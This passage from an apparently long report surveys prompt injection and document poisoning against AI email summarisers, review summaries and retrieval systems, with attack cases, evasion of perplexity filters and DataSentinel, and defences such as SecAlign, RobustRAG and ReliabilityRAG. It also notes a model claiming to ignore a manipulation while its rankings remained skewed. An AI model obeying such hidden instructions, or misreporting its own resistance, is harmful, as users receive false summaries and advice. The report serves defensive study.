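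The count covers attempts, whether or not they worked. The Decoder reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the reported behaviour. Microsoft's report describes a finance chief signing a multimillion-dollar contract on a biased recommendation, but only as a scenario.

### Email

An inbox is the closest real counterpart to a company's internal files, because both colleagues and strangers write to it and an assistant may summarise all of it. The clearest recent result is a laboratory demonstration from August 2026, described in Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*. The security company Forcepoint built an Outlook add-in that sent each email to Claude Haiku 4.5 for a summary. The researchers then tested it with an email about an invoice, which included an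 extra passage in white, zero-size text.

The recipient saw 537 characters, while the model received 1,009. In all ten runs, the summary gave a false date and a false amount of €46,200, more than five times the real one. It left out the real deadline and a person named in the visible text, and it never mentioned that the email contained two conflicting accounts.

Forcepoint tested no commercial summariser, and Gibney reports no replies from vendors. He says the attack did not target Outlook or the model, and that an add-in with no safeguards is the most vulnerable design possible. He expects other models to behave similarly in such a system but didn't test any. The ten runs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers used one message and set the model's randomness to zero, so each run was close to a repeat of the last.

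An attacker may not need hidden text. *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026) reports on a follow-up by Forcepoint with 60 runs under six conditions. A forged email thread with nothing hidden and no command to the model could also get false amounts and dates into a summary.

Other researchers have demonstrated attacks on products that people use. In July 2025, the security group 0din showed that hidden text could make Gemini add a false security warning and a fake support number to an email summary, according to IT Brew (2025). Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* reports that Google said it had seen no sign of attackers using the method. Permiso's work on Copilot, mentioned earlier, was a similar demonstration.

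On 7 October 2026, the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose emails contained hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the instructions could make an assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden text instructing the summarising model to add an urgent request to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the article mentions no assistant that followed the instructions and no employee who paid.

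Sublime Security, another email security company, found phishing messages padded with hidden text such as a newsletter or an entire romance novel, apparently to make an AI filter classify them as harmless. One of its engineers had seen a few dozen cases in a week but told IT Brew, "We did not see it work" (*Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks*). In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. All three companies sell protection against email attacks, so they have little reason to play down the danger.

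### Why these cases are easier than a review summary

In most of these cases, the attacker wrote the whole text that the model had to summarise or judge, such as a résumé or an email. The attacker didn't have to get the document retrieved, because the user or the software gave it to the model. No other author's text contradicted the hidden passage, and the attacker knew exactly what came before and after it.

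An injection in one review among many would also make up a smaller share of the text. Forcepoint's hidden passage accounted for 47% of the characters in the email. At about four characters per token, the same passage would be roughly 3% of the text if added to a hundred reviews of the average length in Wang's data. A short injection can still succeed, as ObliInjection showed, but that attack needed hours of optimisation, and the hand-written injection tested alongside it seldom worked among a hundred reviews. A 98% success rate on single research papers therefore doesn't show how often a similar instruction would work in one review among many.

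In an August 2025 demonstration involving text from several people, three Israeli researchers put instructions into calendar invitations, emails and the titles of shared documents. When a user asked Gemini to summarise their schedule and then thanked it, the assistant opened the windows and turned on the boiler in a real apartment. Search Engine Journal reports that Google added several protections before the researchers published their findings. Among these cases, the shared document titles come about as close as any to a planted company file, although researchers planted them for a demonstration.

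None of these sources reports a confirmed case of someone using a product review or a shared company file to manipulate an AI summary. For reviews, this may be partly because instructions are hard to hide. Most of the cases above relied on white or tiny type, which a plain-text review form doesn't allow, so shoppers could read the instruction too. Public reviews are also easy to search for telltale words, as Brown did with papers. A company's Word documents and PDFs, however, can hide text as easily as a résumé can. Outsiders can't search a firm's shared drive, and a firm that found a planted file would have little reason to announce it.

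## Filtering documents and training models to ignore embedded instructions

An operator can screen documents one at a time before the model reads them, or use a model trained to ignore instructions in documents. Most of the hidden instructions found in real documents were in white or tiny type, which software can delete during screening. An altered review in visible text requires a different check, and a fluent false report that contains no instructions may pass any check that looks for them.

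### Limits on who can add documents, and records of who did

The simplest precaution is to limit who can add documents. This makes attacks rarer but no less likely to succeed. It suits a folder of audited accounts, which only a few people need to write to. A shop can't restrict its reviews that far, but it can accept them only from people who bought the product, so an attacker has to pay for at least one purchase. Neither limit stops someone like Eve, the saleswoman in the Copilot example, who was allowed to save files on the company drive.

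A company can instead leave the drive open and limit which folders the retriever searches for each subject. If it searched only the finance department's folder for questions about revenue, Eve's report would never reach the model when Bob asked about sales. But someone has to write these rules for each subject and keep them up to date, and many subjects have no official folder.

Provenance, a record of who wrote a document, when and with what authority, lets software make this choice file by file. The system has to store the record separately from the text, so that the document's author can't edit it. Attackers already imitate such records inside their documents. AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, adds an endorsement from a suitable institution and a recent date. A forged correction can name the chief financial officer, but the upload record would still show that it came from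 someone else's account.

The benefit of a provenance record depends on how the system uses it. If the system only puts the author's name above the passage, the model may ignore the name, because it is just more text in the prompt. A fixed rule that ranks or excludes documents by source doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Even with such a rule, provenance gives little information about a review from a genuine but unknown buyer. It can also make a false claim more credible, as with Bob's memo, which repeated Eve's figures under an executive's name. To prevent that, the record would have to show that Bob copied the figures from an assistant's answer.

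People who approve new documents may not notice a fluent forgery. In Qian's small study, participants judged 78% of SilentRetrieval's passages likely to pass a review, compared with 12% of passages from an older attack whose text reads badly. Participants rated the passages' plausibility in a simplified setting, so the study doesn't show how many would get past real moderators.

### Removing text that people can't see

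Programs that extract text from a file normally include characters that a reader can't see. A filter can check each character's colour, size and position, and delete any characters that are white on white, close to zero in size or outside the page. Alternatively, the system can turn each page into an image and extract the text from the image, so the model receives only what a person could have read. In Forcepoint's test with the false invoice, the first method would have removed the whole hidden passage.

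Either method can damage legitimate files. Reading text from an image sometimes gets characters wrong, and one wrong digit in a sales report can do as much harm as a forged one. Removing invisible text can also delete legitimate content, such as picture descriptions for blind readers. These drawbacks seem minor for résumés and emails, where most of the known tricks relied on hidden text. But both methods remove only hidden text. An attacker can put the same instruction in ordinary black type and count on nobody reading the file closely, and neither method would remove an instruction typed into a plain review form, where all the text is visible.

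### Perplexity filters

The strings that a search program produces look like nonsense, and a language model can measure this. Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts a text:

PPL(d) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens in the document d, and P is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter removes any document whose perplexity is above a set limit.

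Shafran's group found that a filter like this separated their blocker documents from genuine passages almost perfectly, but the group had not tried to evade it. Wang and colleagues assumed the attacker knows which filter the shop uses. They set the limit so that fewer than 1% of 10,000 genuine Amazon reviews would exceed it. In testing, the filter missed 92.6% of altered reviews and wrongly removed 3.6% of other genuine ones.

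To evade the filter, the team simply put an ordinary review in front of the altered text. Perplexity depends on an average over all tokens, so normal text dilutes the nonsense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 40-token string has an average loss (the negative logarithm in the formula) of 6, which gives a perplexity of about 403. A normal review of 120 tokens with an average loss of 3 has a perplexity of about 20. Together they have an average loss of

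(40 × 6 + 120 × 3) / 160 = 3.75

and a perplexity of about 43, which is much closer to the normal review than to the string. The disguise cost the attacker little. In a separate test without any filter, altered reviews that began with an ordinary one still succeeded 94.4% of the time on average, compared with 99.0% without the addition.

A filter that scored each short stretch of text separately would prevent this kind of dilution, but Wang's group didn't test one. Such a filter would probably also remove more honest reviews, since a part number, a run of emojis or a sentence in another language can look improbable on its own.

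### Known-answer detection and DataSentinel

Another kind of detector, known-answer detection, tests whether a document can take control of a model. The operator picks a random key and asks a separate model to repeat it while ignoring the document that follows. If the document contains an instruction strong enough to take over a summariser, it may also take over this model, in which case the key will be missing from the reply. The attacker can't include the key in the document because they can't predict it.

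The method detects an injection when the model follows it, so a model that resists injections makes a poor detector. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detection model to be easier to hijack than an ordinary one. The training repeats two steps for a set number of rounds. First, a search program looks for injected text that misleads the main model but still lets the detection model repeat its key. The researchers then adjust the detection model so that it fails to repeat the key when given this text but still repeats it when given a clean document. Each round therefore trains the detector on attacks designed to beat its latest version.

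In the DataSentinel paper's own tests, which covered seven tasks, six models and nine existing attacks, the detector hardly ever flagged a clean document and missed at most 7% of injected ones. Ordinary known-answer detection missed up to 21% of machine-optimised injections and flagged up to 10% of clean documents on some tasks.

DataSentinel did much worse against ObliInjection. During their search, Wang and colleagues discarded any candidate text that DataSentinel flagged, which required access to the detector but not to its key. DataSentinel missed 79.6% of the altered reviews and wrongly flagged only 0.2% of genuine ones. Yuqi Jia and Neil Gong worked on both papers, so this result doesn't come from a rival group. The team made only 50 altered reviews. Neither this miss rate nor the perplexity filter's corresponds to a whole number of reviews out of 50, so both are probably averages over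 repeated trials.

After the changes that helped them evade detection, the altered reviews still misled the summariser in 85.5% to 100% of attempts, depending on the model, with an average of about 92%. If evading DataSentinel and misleading the summariser were independent, about 73% of attempts would do both.

Repeated attempts against the detector are one likely reason for the difference from DataSentinel's own tests, but Liu and colleagues had also tried attacks adapted to it. They found that the detector remained highly effective when the injected text asked for a different task from the operator's, but was less effective when the two tasks were the same. In that case, a document can change the result by supplying misleading material for the task, without any command to do something else, so nothing in it makes the detection model omit its key. Wang's group classed the attacker's goal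 as a summary, the same task as the operator's, so this weakness may have contributed to the difference. It would matter even more for an attacker who wanted a full summary with a harsher tone, because the model is already being asked for a full summary.

### What false alarms cost

A detector's false alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose 1,000 products have 100 reviews each, and only one of those reviews has been altered. At the rates Wang and colleagues measured, DataSentinel would flag about 200 genuine reviews and have about a one-in-five chance of catching the altered one. Paying people to read the flagged reviews would be mostly a waste.

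Automatically deleting flagged reviews does little harm to a shop's summaries, since a summary of 99 reviews is about as good as one of 100. Deletion is riskier with a company's internal files, because a wrongly deleted sales report may be the only document with the answer. The assistant would then reply that it lacks the information, which is the result that a blocker document is meant to produce.

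Attackers can also exploit a deletion rule. If anyone can comment on a page, a crude instruction in a comment could make the filter throw out the whole page. Wang's group mentions PromptLocate, a method that finds where in a document the injected text lies. A system that located the text correctly could remove it and keep the rest.

### Training models to ignore instructions in documents

StruQ and SecAlign defend against embedded instructions by changing the model. StruQ gives the prompt a fixed structure, with special markers around the operator's instruction and around the data. Software deletes these markers from documents before they reach the model, so that a document can't appear to end the data section and begin a new instruction. StruQ then trains the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it.

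SecAlign trains on pairs of responses. For a prompt x with an instruction hidden in its data, the response y⁺ does the operator's task and y⁻ does what the hidden instruction asks. The method, called direct preference optimisation, reduces

−log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The value falls when the model becomes more likely to write the good response, relative to where it started, and less likely to write the bad one. StruQ only shows the model what to write, while SecAlign also shows it what to avoid.

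In the small test by Shafran's group on a Mistral model, SecAlign stopped every embedded instruction and nearly all the optimised strings. Wang's group tested both methods on Llama-3-8B, using reviews they had optimised against the protected models. The software deletes the special markers, so the group replaced them with other tokens that the model represents similarly.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | ObliInjection's success |
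|---|---|
| No special training | 99.4% |
| StruQ | 77.9% |
| SecAlign | 63.8% |
| SecAlign, trained further on similar attacks | 53.3% |
| The same model, attacked with a differently built review | 81.0% |

The team trained the model further on 5,000 examples, half of them clean. Each of the others contained ten reviews and one altered review in a random position, and the good response was whatever the model wrote when the altered review was missing. The team varied the attacker's goal so that the model wouldn't just learn to avoid one sentence. The training lowered the attack's success rate by only about ten percentage points, even though the test attacks resembled those used in training.

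The trained model resisted much less when the team optimised the whole text of the altered review. Their main attack keeps a short readable instruction fixed and optimises only the strings around it. On the ordinary Llama-3-8B, the new form succeeded 94.6% of the time, compared with 99.4% for the main one, so it wasn't stronger in general. The trained model had probably learned to recognise a particular kind of altered review instead of a general rule about instructions in data. Wang and colleagues say that defences trained on known attacks often fail against attacks unlike those seen in training. The training examples were also shorter than the tests, because the recommended training length left room for only ten reviews, while each test used a hundred.

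Adding a label such as "Review 12 says:" before each review helped even less: attacks still succeeded 96.3% of the time on average across seven ordinary models. Wang's group also points out that training like StruQ's and SecAlign's can make a model less useful for its normal work.

### How far this applies to newer models

Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, and a shop that buys access to a leading model gets one with far more training of every kind. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta now routinely test for prompt injection before they release a model. A low attack success rate in such a test is reassuring about the attacks the company tried, but it can carry over poorly to others. For example, the success rate for the retrained version of SecAlign depended on how the attacker had built the text.

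In outside tests, recent models have varied in how well they resist injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted most attacks in the experiments on compliance paperwork, but OpenAI's models were easy to sway when Paeng, an independent researcher, had them rank wireless earbuds. One document in 40, containing an instruction and some extra text on the subject, raised a brand's share of top-two places from 24% to 82% on GPT-5.4 and from 32% to 100% on the smaller GPT-5-nano. The extra text may account for part of this, because persuasive writing without any instruction raised the share on GPT-5.4 to 50%.

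Unlike ObliInjection, neither experiment used strings optimised against the model under test, so the result for Claude Sonnet 5 may underestimate what a determined attacker could achieve. But that attacker would have much less access to Claude than Wang's group had to Llama, whose parameters are public.

### When an instruction harms the brand it praises

In the earbud rankings described earlier, the same kind of instruction lowered the position of the brand, Edifier, on two Claude models. Paeng presented this result, called the Injection Paradox, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. According to the abstract, an injection in one document caused the steepest fall, in which Claude Opus 4.6 went from recommending Edifier in 54% of trials to none of 50. But that document also contained persuasive writing and was about three times its original length. With the injection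 alone, the rate was 8%.

Replacing the altered document with a review of another brand raised the rate at which Opus recommended Edifier to 28% of trials, so the attacker would have done better to publish nothing. Paeng suggests that the model trusts the whole brand less after finding an injection in one of its documents. Altering a document about Apple's earbuds left Edifier's rate at 46%, a change that could be due to chance, so Opus didn't become suspicious of everything it read.

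The evidence for a penalty on the whole brand comes mostly from Opus. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the injection reduced the brand's rate from 26% to 8%, but removing the document also reduced it to 8%. Sonnet may therefore have ignored the document, as a good filter would. Adding the persuasive writing and extra length lowered the rate to 2%, a difference of only three trials in 50. Paeng acknowledges that the results fit a judgement about the brand no better than they fit a simpler explanation, that the model reacts to words associated with the brand. The documents were all in Korean, and the test skipped the retrieval step.

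Paeng also tried to restore the brand's position by changing the operator's instructions.

| Added to the operator's instructions | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 8% |
| General warning about advertising and manipulation | 12% | 2% |
| Warning about injected instructions | 20% | 6% |
| List of product features to judge by | 36% | 22% |
| Both the injection warning and the list | 34% | 6% |
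| Request to check each document for an injection first | 4% | 0% |
| No injection in the documents | 54% | 26% |

Telling the models what to judge by, such as battery life and price, worked better than warning them about attacks. In the last of these defences, Opus identified the injection in every trial. In 96% of trials it also wrote that it would disregard the manipulation and judge every product on its merits, yet it put the targeted product in its top two in only 4%. An operator who read only the model's explanation would think the defence had worked, and so would a developer who counted an injection as resisted whenever the model didn't follow it.

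Paeng raises the possibility that a company could use this behaviour to harm a competitor by planting an instruction that praises the competitor's product, but did not test this separately. The experiments partly cover this case, because the model's input doesn't show who planted an instruction, and the altered document was a blog review of the kind anyone can write. But Paeng altered a document that was already in the collection. A rival would have to add a new document and get the system to retrieve it, and any praise in that document might offset some of the damage.

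The results for other brands suggest that sabotage would be unreliable. When Paeng altered one of eight documents about Apple's earbuds, using the persuasively written version, Opus's recommendations of them fell from 76% to 42%. With one of seven documents about Samsung's, they fell from 34% to 20%, which could be chance. On Sonnet, the changes for both brands were small enough to be chance, and on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both brands were recommended more often. The OpenAI models would probably also have recommended the competitor more often, judging by their results for Edifier. A saboteur would need to know which model the shop uses, and could end up increasing the rival's recommendations.

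### False documents that contain no instruction

DataSentinel, StruQ and SecAlign all depend on a difference between following the operator's instructions and following instructions in the document. A fluent false report contains no instructions for them to detect or ignore.

Attacks of this kind got past most of the defences tested against them. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a language-model detector caught only 10% of the documents made by CorruptRAG, an attack that calls the true answer outdated, but flagged 20% of genuine texts. It was therefore twice as likely to flag a genuine document as a malicious one, so an operator who used it to filter documents might have made the attack easier.

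The table shows how three other defences affected attack success on Natural Questions. Each comparison uses an attack that Zhang's group ran under the same conditions.

| Defence | Comparison attack | CorruptRAG, simple version | CorruptRAG, rewritten as connected prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | Plain falsehood: 69% → 65% | 97% → 91% | 95% → 90% |
| Warning the model about injected instructions | Explicit command: 78% → 63% | 94% → 94% | 93% → 92% |
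| Giving the model more correct information | Plain falsehood: 69% → 14% | 97% → 80% | 95% → 81% |

The warning had almost no effect on CorruptRAG, as expected if the model never treated the document as an instruction. Adding correct information worked very well against a plain falsehood because the model then had more true passages to weigh against it. It worked much less well against CorruptRAG because the document already contained an explanation for why other sources would disagree. This defence also requires the operator to have information known to be correct, which is unavailable for many of the questions people ask an assistant.

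Perplexity filters do no better, since these documents aren't improbable. AuthChain's documents had an average perplexity of 33.4, compared with 69.9 for PoisonedRAG's and 381.1 for HijackRAG's, which include a command. *One Shot Dominance* also reports that AuthChain got past two defences, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, more easily than those older attacks did.

Qian's results show that a perplexity filter has difficulty separating fluent injected documents from genuine passages. Genuine passages had an average perplexity of 28.4, and 95% of them scored below 48.6. A limit of 50 would therefore remove slightly fewer than 5% of genuine passages, but it caught only 8.7% of SilentRetrieval's documents. The same limit caught 94.2% of documents from Joint-GCG, which doesn't optimize for fluency. Lowering the limit to 30 would remove a large share of genuine passages without solving the problem. When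 Qian made the documents with a maximum perplexity of 30, they averaged 24.7, below the average for genuine passages, and the model still endorsed the false answer for 49.2% of questions.

Reranking, in which a second model rescores the retrieved passages, did somewhat better. It reduced endorsements of the false answer from 57.5% to 46.8%, and to 41.5% when the system also matched keywords. Qian then used the second model's scores in the search that produced the false document, which raised the rates to 51.2% and 44.1%. Making each document then took 42 minutes with reranking alone and 51 with keyword matching added, up from 15. Larger ranking models kept out more of the false documents, but Qian didn't try to adapt the attack to them. Because these models score relevance, they can still rank a well-made forgery highly.

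Detectors that learn from examples came closest to assessing the content. Qian tested two, one of which measures how far a document's vector lies from those of genuine documents. They caught 31.6% and 34.2% of the false documents. The fake-news classifier that Li's group tried against TabooRAG also missed most attacks.

A detector of this kind can learn how forgeries tend to be worded, but not what a particular company earned last quarter. A forged report with the right format and a plausible figure differs from the true one only in that figure. Detecting it would require a trusted source, such as the company's accounts. An assistant with access to the accounts could take the figure directly from them, and would need the other documents only for questions the accounts don't answer.

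## Reading each document separately and combining the results

A system can limit how much any one hostile document changes the summary, rather than relying on filters to keep every such document out. A model reads each document in a separate prompt, and a program combines the results by a fixed rule. These two steps are called isolation and aggregation. An instruction hidden in one review can still mislead the model call that reads it, but it never reaches the calls that read the others.

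### A product recommender

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this idea to an assistant that recommends products. A shopper names a category, such as toasters, and the assistant searches a shop, reads the reviews and describes each product's benefits and downsides. The assistant can't buy anything, so an attacker can only corrupt its advice. The attacker does this by posting a review containing an instruction to promote one product or discredit others.

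The simplest design puts all the reviews into one prompt, as in the ObliInjection experiment. This requires no extra work from the shopper, but a review of one toaster can make the assistant recommend another. The assistant could also quote a review in support of each point. The shopper would then have to read the quotations and perhaps count them, because a complaint may come from one buyer or from fifty. Even when quotations support the praise for a recommended toaster, they can't show that an attacker made the assistant leave out a better one. Attackers can also see which passages the assistant quotes and write new reviews to match.

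The safest design considered borrows from map-reduce, a method of splitting a large computation into independent parts. A separate model call reads each review and fills in a form with fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". The program then adds up the forms and lists the best products. At most, a hostile review can cause the model to tick every box for the product it reviews, which an enthusiastic review could also do. However, someone has to choose the categories. A shopper who doesn't know the product may miss important ones, though a model can suggest some.

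The form has to be strict because if the model could write free text on it, an attacker could make it write an instruction that might mislead any model reading the forms. Beurer-Kellner's group therefore allows a model in the combining step only if software first checks that the forms can't carry an instruction, for example by accepting only numbers. The group argues for the design based on its structure and did not test it in an experiment.

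### Counting labels

The influence of one review is easy to calculate under this design. Suppose 100 people have reviewed a pair of headphones, and the model has ticked "poor battery" on 12 of the forms. An attacker now adds a review. Whatever the review contains, the program counts it once, so the new total is at most 13 of 101. In general, if x of n reviews have a label, one more review can raise the share by at most

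(x + 1)/(n + 1) − x/n = (n − x) / (n(n + 1))

which here is 0.9 percentage points. An altered review that could replace a whole summary with "The product is useless!" can now only put the wrong ticks on one form. The program can insert the totals into a ready-made sentence or have a model phrase them. That model would see only labels and numbers, so no reviewer's text could influence it.

A cut-off can give one review more weight than this. If the shop mentions a complaint only when at least 13 buyers have made it, the attacker's review is enough to put the battery complaint into the summary. Printing the count next to the complaint would help by showing readers that it came from 13 of 101 buyers.

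The form also discards most of what people wrote. If a buyer says that the battery lasts two days but drains overnight in the cold, the model has to tick either "good battery" or "poor battery". This is worst for rare but serious complaints. If one buyer in a hundred reports that the charger caught fire, that complaint counts the same as one about the colour of the box, and a summary of common themes would leave out both.

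If the shop added a "safety hazard" label and displayed a warning after a single report, a rival could put a fire warning on the product with one false report. No counting rule can let through one honest warning and stop one false one, because the two forms are identical. Someone at the shop would have to investigate such reports, which is practical only if there are few of them.

Groups of fake reviews also remain a problem, as they are for Amazon's summaries, because the program counts every one of them.

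### Why leaving out one review doesn't help

Some defences that need less computation still put the reviews into a single prompt. Labelling each review barely weakened ObliInjection. Wang's group had no more success when it removed one randomly chosen review before the model wrote its summary, as the attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time. With a hundred reviews, a random choice has only a 1% chance of removing the altered one.

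Leaving out many more reviews would work better. If the model reads a random 20 of the 100, it has a 20% chance of reading the altered one. A shop could have the model write 15 summaries from different samples of 20, and about 12 would be free of the attack. But the shop would then have to combine 15 pieces of prose. A program can't simply count them as votes, as it could with fixed options, because two unaffected summaries may say the same thing in different words.

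### Voting on answers

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) address this problem for RAG systems with a method called RobustRAG, described in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the user's question from each retrieved passage separately, or returns "I don't know". For multiple-choice questions, the program then picks the most common answer.

This rule makes it possible to prove that some answers can't change. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and an attacker injects one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked genuine passage. Nine genuine ones remain. If five of them support answer A and three support B, the injected passage can bring B up to four votes, and A still wins. If A leads by only four votes to three, the injected passage can force a tie, and there is no guarantee. The winner is safe when

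(votes for the winner) − (votes for the runner-up) > k′

where the votes come from the genuine passages and k′ is the number of injected ones. The proof doesn't depend on what the injected passages contain. It therefore also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, even by someone who knows exactly how the defence works.

Xiang's group calculated that, with one injected passage among ten, the correct answer was safe in this sense for 71% of multiple-choice questions with Mistral-7B and 69% with Llama-2-7B, both small, older models. Without an attack, the models answered 81% and 78% correctly. The 71% and 69% figures are certified minimums for accuracy on a set of test questions and do not guarantee any particular answer in everyday use. To calculate them, the researchers had to know which passages were genuine and what the right answer was, and a company knows neither when an employee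 asks a question.

Open questions are harder because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It drops the rarer ones, and a model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any passages. For short answers, a keyword had to appear in at least

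μ = min(0.2 × n, 3)

answers, where n is the number of passages from which the model gave an answer. If all ten passages produce one, μ is 2, and a false name that appears in only one of them is dropped. But if five or fewer produce one, μ is at most 1, and the false name survives alongside the true one. The certified share for short answers was only 26% to 38%.

Another version of RobustRAG combines the passages as the model writes. For each new token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when reading each passage separately. No passage can add more than 1 to any token's total, so its influence is limited. This version requires access to the model's probabilities, but it loses less detail in longer texts. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, the task closest to summarising, a language model rated the results at 78.4 out of 100 with no defence, 71.2 with combined probabilities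 and 64.8 with keywords. Prompt injection succeeded every time without a defence and never with either version.

RobustRAG makes a separate call for each of the ten passages, but it took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system because each call reads just one short passage. A more basic limit is that the genuine passages containing the answer must outnumber the injected ones. The certified share fell to zero once half of the passages were injected. Xiang and colleagues argue that even a person could not then answer reliably from the passages alone.

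### Questions that need several documents

Reading each document separately suits questions that a single passage can answer. When the steps of an answer are spread over two passages, a model that reads only one of them should output "I don't know". A forged document that contains every step, like AuthChain's, could then be the only one that leads to an answer.

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) report results in *TrustRAG* that fit this explanation. They compared RobustRAG with their own defence on Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, using a single injected document made with PoisonedRAG. Each cell in the table gives the attack's success rate, then the system's accuracy without an attack.

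| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% / 78% | 51% / 69% | 43% / 82% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 27% / 54% | 9% / 57% | 9% / 72% |
| TrustRAG, first stage only | 54% / 74% | 40% / 66% | 44% / 79% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | 13% / 78% | 11% / 69% | 12% / 82% |

RobustRAG lost 24 percentage points of accuracy on HotpotQA's multi-step questions, compared with 12 and 10 on the other two datasets, and more attacks succeeded. RobustRAG can instead have the model read small groups of passages together, which might bring both halves of an answer into one prompt. But larger groups mean fewer votes, which weakens the guarantee.

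### Comparing documents with what the model already knows

TrustRAG's first stage looks for documents that are too similar to one another. It sorts the vectors of the retrieved documents into two clusters and removes a cluster that looks like the work of one attacker. A single forged document has no other forgeries to resemble, and Zhou's group designed this stage to leave it for the next one. Across three attacks and three datasets, the attack success rate with the first stage alone was 40% to 72%, about the same as with no defence. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a newer defence that also looks for forged documents lying close together, so it probably misses a single forged document too.

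In TrustRAG's second stage, the model writes down information about the question from its training, compares this with the documents and discards whatever conflicts. This lowered the attack success rate to between 6% and 13% without reducing accuracy. But the questions were about public facts, and Mistral-Nemo answered 57% to 70% of them correctly without any documents.

In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested TrustRAG on questions about invented events, which a model couldn't have learned about in training. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 29% to 6%. A company's internal figures are more like these invented events than like public facts, so an assistant protected by TrustRAG might fail to answer many ordinary questions about them.

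Jung's group also tested an attack that exceeds RobustRAG's limit. They injected ten documents per question, disguised so that they wouldn't cluster together, and RobustRAG offered little protection because the forgeries were no longer a minority. On HotpotQA questions, the attack's average success rate across the defences tested was 62% for GPT-5.4-mini and 55% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Attackers could add that many pages to an open wiki more easily than to a restricted folder.

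### Keeping the largest group that agrees

*ReliabilityRAG*, by Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), removes documents that contradict the others. The model first answers the question from each document alone. A second, smaller model then compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. A model then writes the final answer from the full text of those documents.

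Suppose document 4 contradicts documents 1 and 2, and documents 3 and 5 contradict each other. The largest consistent sets are {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5}. The program chooses the first because document 3 ranks higher in the search results than document 5. With up to 20 documents, there are at most about a million possible sets, and a computer can check them all in milliseconds.

Shen's group proved that if at most a fifth of the documents are forged and the smaller model makes few enough mistakes, the chance that a forgery gets into the chosen set shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows. If that model made no mistakes, the defence would work as long as fewer than half the documents were forged. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contained an injected instruction. The first three columns of figures give accuracy on Natural Questions, and the last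 three give a score out of 100 for writing biographies.

| Defence | Questions: no attack | Injected document ranked 1st | Ranked 10th | Biographies: no attack | Ranked 1st | Ranked 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

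ReliabilityRAG preserves the quality of longer texts because the final model reads whole documents instead of keywords. It runs fairly quickly, taking 0.61 seconds per question with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.17 seconds for an ordinary system. However, if a forged document gets into the chosen set, the final model reads its full text in the same prompt as the genuine documents.

For searches that return 50 documents, Shen's group used a version that draws small random samples, favoring higher-ranked documents. In a test on Mistral-7B, a forged document reached the final set for 61% of questions when it ranked first, but only 0.8% when it ranked last. The researchers then tried to evade the check by making the forged document lead to the answer "A or B", where A was true and B false, because the smaller model rarely treats this as contradicting A. The forged document then reached the final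 set for 72% of questions, but accuracy didn't fall because the model usually chose A.

Shen and colleagues use search rank as a sign of reliability because search engines have worked to prevent its manipulation for more than two decades. The retriever in a company's assistant usually has no such protection, and an attacker can often get a document ranked first just by copying the question into it. Xiang's group, some of whom also worked on ReliabilityRAG, had earlier avoided relying on rank or timestamps because attackers can manipulate both.

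The method would also work poorly for product reviews. If 70 buyers praise a battery and 30 complain about it, the largest set of reviews that don't contradict each other on that point contains only the 70, so the summary would omit every complaint. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes a consistent majority, and suggest that a later version could present several points of view.

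### Scoring sources by their agreement

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) aims to reward honest authors as well as resist attacks. Authors want their work to appear in AI summaries, so if a summary includes only sources that other sources support, authors should do best by checking the facts and reporting them truthfully.

The method splits the sources at random into two halves. A model drafts a summary of one half and breaks it into individual claims. It then checks whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim, and the program uses the results to score the sources in the other half. Authors therefore can't influence the claims used to judge their own text. The method repeats this process with the halves swapped, and the model writes the final summary from the sources that score above a threshold.

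The score rewards agreement only if it exceeds what chance would produce. For two sources that take a position on every claim, it is on average

P(same verdict on the same claim) − P(same verdict on two different claims)

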